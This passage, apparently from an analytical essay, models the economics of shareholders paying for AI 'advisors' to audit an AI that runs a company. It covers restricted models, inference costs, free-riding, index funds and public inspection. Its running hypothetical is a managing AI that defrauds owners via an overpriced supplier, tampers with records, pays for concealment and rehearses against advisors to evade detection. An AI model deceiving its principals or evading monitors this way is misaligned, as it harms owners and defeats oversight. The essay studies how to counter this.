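Some models are unavailable to most owners at any price. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. It costs the same, but Anthropic supplies it only to organisations it has verified. OpenAI likewise limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. An advisor doesn't need these models to compare prices, but investigating whether the managing AI had broken into the accounts system and altered records might require skills that the public model's safeguards block.

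Other limits are temporary. In April 2026 Anthropic let only a handful of organisations use its first Mythos model, because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. It released a public version less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. The restricted version cost $25 and $125 per million tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for the public one, according to Quartz (2026). During those months, a company with access could have been run by an AI more capable than any advisor its owners could rent.

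A developer that ran companies itself could use models it hadn't released to anyone. Owners would then have no independent test results to estimate the capability gap between those models and their advisors'. They might at least ask for a rule that any AI managing a company must be a model their advisors can also rent.

Somebody else can also switch off a rented advisor. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's announcements that Fable 5 had become unavailable and that access was back. An owner who lost access to their advisor in the week before a shareholder vote would have a serious problem.

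She can avoid this with an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

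How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity and a September estimate of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Nobody seems to have measured the lag for auditing. The managing AI can also rehearse more easily against an open-weight advisor, because it can download a copy.

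### The cost of keeping pace

An advisor four months behind the frontier may be good enough for one year's audit, but an owner has to keep paying for one, and the cost depends on whether the job gets harder.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. It fell fastest for the most capable models. On the science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

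Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends are possible because the best models were larger and reasoned at much greater length. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the bill still rises tenfold.

If the advisor only has to do the same job equally well, and the cost falls fivefold a year, the owner's $240,000 investigation will cost $48,000 after one year and less than $10,000 after two. If the advisor has to match the best model, and that cost triples each year, the investigation will cost $720,000 after one year and $2.2 million after two, even though her share of the overcharge has not grown.

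Staying a little behind saves a lot. Let *r* be the factor by which the cost of running the best model grows each year, and *f* the factor by which a fixed capability gets cheaper. An advisor that is *L* years behind the frontier costs this fraction of the frontier price:

*1/(r·f)^L*.

With *r* at 3 and *f* at 5, an advisor four months behind costs about 40% as much as one at the frontier, and an advisor a year behind costs about 7%. The cost of either still triples every year, because each advisor follows the frontier at a fixed delay.

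More recent estimates of how fast prices are falling differ widely. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the fall at 13-fold in a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 list prices and an estimate of each model's capability. It found that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, a factor of only 1.7. All of that decline came in 2025.

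The 13-fold figure follows the cheapest way of getting a given result, while Zhu's index covers models across the whole market, so an owner who shops around will do better than the index. But she wants to know how much a finished investigation costs. An August version of Zhu's paper estimated the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that estimate in November because the data could not show whether the price had risen or fallen.

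November's releases suggest that prices are still falling. OpenAI reports that the mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6 Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost, less than three months after Astra's release. Epoch AI has also argued, in reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, that expensive inference may be a temporary problem because the cost of any given capability falls so quickly. This helps an owner who needs last year's capability, but it helps less if the managing AI has this year's.

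Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best models may become concentrated among big spenders, which would fit Kulveit's argument that companies will outspend individuals. About half of the measured progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending, but a limited budget made much less difference on the mathematics and programming tests. An owner with a fixed budget might therefore keep up well at some kinds of checking but not at others.

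### How much a shareholder will spend

A shareholder who can afford an advisor may still decide that it is not worth her while. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose the managing AI spends *h* on hiding the overcharge and the owner spends *x* on her advisor, including the people who check its flags. Each dollar of her budget does as much to reveal the scheme as *k* dollars do to hide it. The advisor's detection rate is its share of the total effort:

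*kx/(kx + h)*.

Economists call this a Tullock contest, and they use it for lawsuits, lobbying and wars as well. Let *V* be the $6 million annual loss, and assume for now that the owners recover all of it whenever the advisor detects the scheme. An owner with a share *s* of the company then expects to save *s·V* times the detection rate. She increases her budget until the last dollar saves her exactly one dollar:

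*s·V·k·h/(kx + h)² = 1*, which gives *x = (√(s·V·k·h) − h)/k*.

If *s·V·k* is no greater than *h*, even the first dollar saves her less than a dollar, so she spends nothing. Otherwise, putting her budget back into the formula gives a detection rate of

*1 − √(h/(s·V·k))*.

The table assumes that the managing AI spends $100,000 on concealment. The last column is the amount one owner spends plus the amount all the owners together still lose.

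| Who pays | Effectiveness per dollar (*k*) | Budget | Detection rate | Total cost to owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | 1 | $675,000 | 87% | $1.4 million |
| Sole owner | 0.5 | $895,000 | 82% | $2.0 million |
| 20% owner | 1 | $246,000 | 71% | $2.0 million |
| 20% owner | 0.5 | $290,000 | 59% | $2.7 million |
| 2% owner | 1 | $9,500 | 9% | $5.5 million |
| 2% owner | 0.5 | $0 | 0% | $6.0 million |

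A small stake may be a bigger problem for an owner than an advisor that is a generation behind. Halving the advisor's effectiveness costs a sole owner about $540,000 a year, while replacing the sole owner with a 2% owner who acts alone costs the shareholders about $4 million. The formula for the detection rate contains the owner's stake, *s*, and the advisor's effectiveness per dollar, *k*, only as a product, so cutting the stake from 100% to 2% lowers the detection rate as much as making the advisor 50 times less effective per dollar.

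Letting the owners of the other 98% of the shares contribute doesn't help. Suppose 50 owners hold 2% each, and all of them can contribute to one advisor and benefit from what it finds. Once their contributions total $9,500, or about $190 each, another dollar saves each owner less than a dollar, so nobody adds more. If they could bind themselves to spend together what a sole owner would, each would pay about $13,500, and each one's expected loss would drop from about $110,000 to $15,500. But each owner would do better still if the other 49 paid for the advisor.

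### Changing the assumptions

The effectiveness *k* measures what a dollar buys, not how capable the model is. A model that costs 80 times as much has to be much better to be worth the price. A cheap model may well have the higher *k* for matching suppliers against a register of company owners, but its *k* may be close to zero for judging an acquisition, and then no budget will help. The comparison between ownership and capability therefore holds only for work that the weaker advisor can do at all.

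The model also makes concealment a fixed cost, when a clever managing AI would respond to the advisor. Suppose that it gains every dollar the owners lose and pays for concealment out of that gain, and that both sides choose their spending with the other's in mind. The managing AI stops when *V·k·x/(kx + h)²* equals 1. Combining this with the owner's condition gives *x = s·h*, and the detection rate becomes

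*s·k/(1 + s·k)*.

A sole owner now detects the scheme only 50% of the time with an equally effective advisor and 33% of the time with one half as effective. The owner with a 2% stake detects it about 2% of the time. Advisor capability matters more than in the first version because the managing AI resists detection more strongly, but dispersed ownership still lowers detection more than a weaker advisor does.

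The owners would be worse off if the managing AI could charge the company, and so its shareholders, for the computing power it used to hide the scheme. If it spent $1 million on concealment instead of $100,000, a sole owner would detect the scheme 59% of the time and an owner with a 20% stake would detect it 9% of the time.

Another assumption is that the owners always get the money back after detection. If they stop only a quarter of what the advisor detects, as in the earlier example, the smallest stake that justifies any spending rises from 1.7% to 6.7%. A 5% shareholder would then no longer pay for an advisor.

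A one-year loss, however, understates the stakes. If exposing the supplier ended a scheme that would otherwise have lasted five years, the 2% owner would be protecting $600,000 of her own money, ignoring interest. She would spend $145,000 and detect the scheme 59% of the time. Free-riding is therefore much less of a problem for lasting schemes than for one-off schemes such as an overpriced acquisition, which also take the most skill to judge.

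The model also leaves out deterrence, and including it makes small ownership stakes look worse. If every detection led to repayment, an additional penalty of about $0.9 million would deter the managing AI at the sole owner's 87% chance of detection. At the 2% owner's 9% chance, the penalty would have to be $63 million.

### Large shareholders and index funds

A company can get most of the benefit of a sole owner from one large shareholder. In the model, a 20% holder raises the detection rate from 9% to 71% at her own expense, and the other shareholders get the protection for free. Mancur Olson described this pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) as the exploitation of the great by the small.

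The model leaves out a drawback of this arrangement. A shareholder big enough to pay for monitoring may also be big enough to choose the board, and so to have the managing AI favour her own companies. Small shareholders can rely on her advisor to catch only schemes that she is not part of.

Real investors do not always behave as the model predicts. In 2021 a new investment firm called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, campaigned against the oil company's strategy and won three seats on its board. Under the model, it should have spent nothing. But it was also building a reputation, and it needed only to persuade other shareholders, including the largest index funds, to vote for its candidates. An owner with a small stake might do the same if her advisor first found strong evidence.

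Index funds hold large stakes in almost every big listed company, but their managers have little reason to pay for an advisor, because the money it saves belongs to the funds' investors. If a fund owns 8% of the $1 billion company and charges its investors 0.05% a year, stopping the overcharge for a year saves the investors $480,000 but adds only $240 a year to the manager's fees. A manager that valued the investors' gain as its own would spend $119,000 and detect 54% of such schemes, but one that considered only its fees would spend nothing. The spending would not attract investors from rival funds either, because those funds track the same index and would get the same gain.

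Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst made this argument in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019). They estimated that each of the three largest index fund managers spent less than 0.2% of its fee income on stewardship, the work of monitoring companies and voting on their affairs. They also thought fund managers had reasons to defer to company executives, including the hope of running a company's pension plan.

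Cheaper AI could change what those small budgets buy. At $2,400 per company, the price of the basic reading described earlier, a frontier model could cover 3,000 companies for $7.2 million. A manager with $7 trillion of assets would pay about $1 per $1 million managed. The benefit to its reputation alone might justify that. But a fund usually has no right to see a company's invoices, so for most companies its advisor would read published accounts and meeting papers instead.

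### Shared advisors and in-house AI

Investors already share the cost of this reading through proxy advisors, of which ISS and Glass Lewis are by far the largest. These firms study the proposals that shareholders vote on and sell their recommendations to funds, with one analysis serving hundreds of clients.

This reduces the cost to each fund but doesn't end free-riding. A fund has to pay to get help with its own vote, but if the advice also stops a bad deal, shareholders who never subscribed gain just as much. Proxy advisors therefore have reason to produce what subscribers need to vote, but little reason to spend months tracing who owns a supplier.

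In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm dropped both firms for its votes at American companies. It replaced them with Proxy IQ, its own AI platform, which analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*). In a client memo quoted by Banking Dive, JPMorgan calls itself the first major investment firm to stop relying on outside proxy advisors for these votes. The business manages more than $7 trillion (Torrenzano, 2026, *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*).

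President Trump had also recently signed an executive order against proxy advisors that it described as foreign-owned and politically motivated. It is hard to say how much of JPMorgan's decision was due to the order and how much to AI making the work cheap enough to bring in-house.

If a dozen big investors each build their own system, a managing AI can't get a scheme past all of them by studying one. Their mistakes will still overlap if the systems run on similar frontier models. Each investor also keeps what it learns, so the others have to pay to learn it again, and a pension fund with $500 million can't build a system like Proxy IQ. A shared advisor avoids the duplication but lets the managing AI practice against just one system. Nobody has published evidence on whether Proxy IQ votes better than the firms it replaced.

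### Charging the company

The simplest way to prevent free-riding is to have the company pay. Every shareholder must then contribute in proportion to her stake. In the model, this would fund the advisor at the level a sole owner would choose, $675,000 a year, which is less than 0.07% of the company's value.

Listed companies already pay for their own auditors in this way, which can compromise the auditors' independence. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing its accounts and about $27 million for consulting and other work, so it had a great deal to lose by upsetting the executives who hired it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring auditors and banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

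An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such rules can matter a lot. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), worked with the regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited polluted less. Because several rules changed at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

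An AI advisor would need similar protection. If the managing AI approves the advisor's invoices, it can pick a lenient model, cut the budget or buy fewer tokens in the month when it signs the supplier contract. The company's rules could fix the budget as a share of the company's value, let shareholders vote on the advisor and give the advisor a contract that management can't cancel. The advisor's developer should not also sell the company its managing AI, for the same reason that Andersen should not have been Enron's consultant while auditing its accounts.

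A company-paid advisor can also work inside the company from the start, while an outside shareholder's advisor has to seek records that the shareholder may have no legal right to see. But the shareholders have to trust whoever supervises the company-paid advisor between votes, presumably the independent directors.

### Lawyers, rewards and public money

If the owners don't pay for an advisor in advance, someone else may, in the hope of a share of what the owners recover. American shareholder lawyers often work for a percentage of the settlement and get nothing if they lose. In the model, a lawyer who gets 25% of the recovery has the same incentive as a 25% shareholder, so the lawyer spends $287,000 and detects 74% of schemes. The lawyer can recruit a client with 50 shares, so it doesn't matter how widely the other shares are spread.

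Lawyers have to choose cases that pay. Their fee comes from recovering losses, so they have no reason to prevent them, and they may accept a quick settlement that is good for them but poor for the shareholders. Concern about this led Congress in 1995 to tell courts to presume that the investor with the largest loss should lead a securities class action. A managing AI also has no money of its own, so the lawyers need a defendant who does, such as the supplier or the developer. Dyck and colleagues found that shareholder lawsuits and the SEC together revealed only a tenth of the frauds that outsiders exposed.

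Government rewards work in much the same way. Since 2010 the SEC has been able to pay people who report violations of securities law 10–30% of the money it collects, when the penalties exceed $1 million. Someone who isn't an employee can qualify by uncovering a fraud through analysis of public documents, so a small investor with a good advisor could in principle earn far more from the reward than from her shares. Anyone with a cheap AI model could then look for fraud, but the SEC would also receive many false alarms unless people had to pay to submit a report.

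Finally, the state can pay for the checking. Correcting a fault in one model can protect every company that uses it, which gives the state a reason to pay that no single shareholder has. Sarbanes-Oxley set a precedent for the funding when it created a board to inspect auditors and charged listed companies an annual fee in proportion to their market value. A public inspector with a similar fee could examine the AI systems that run companies on the developers' premises and test advisors on planted cases, so that small owners wouldn't have to.

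The state could also help with access to restricted models. Anthropic developed its verification programme for life scientists in coordination with the US government, according to the Free Press Journal. A similar programme could give licensed auditors access to restricted models when the managing AI may have tampered with the company's systems.

Public funding has its own agency problem. Officials don't get any of the $6 million they save, their budget depends on politicians, and the companies that pay the fee will lobby to keep it low. An inspector with an annual budget would also struggle if the cost of running the best models did triple within a year. It could keep up more easily if it required developers to supply the computing power for an inspection as a condition of selling a managing AI.
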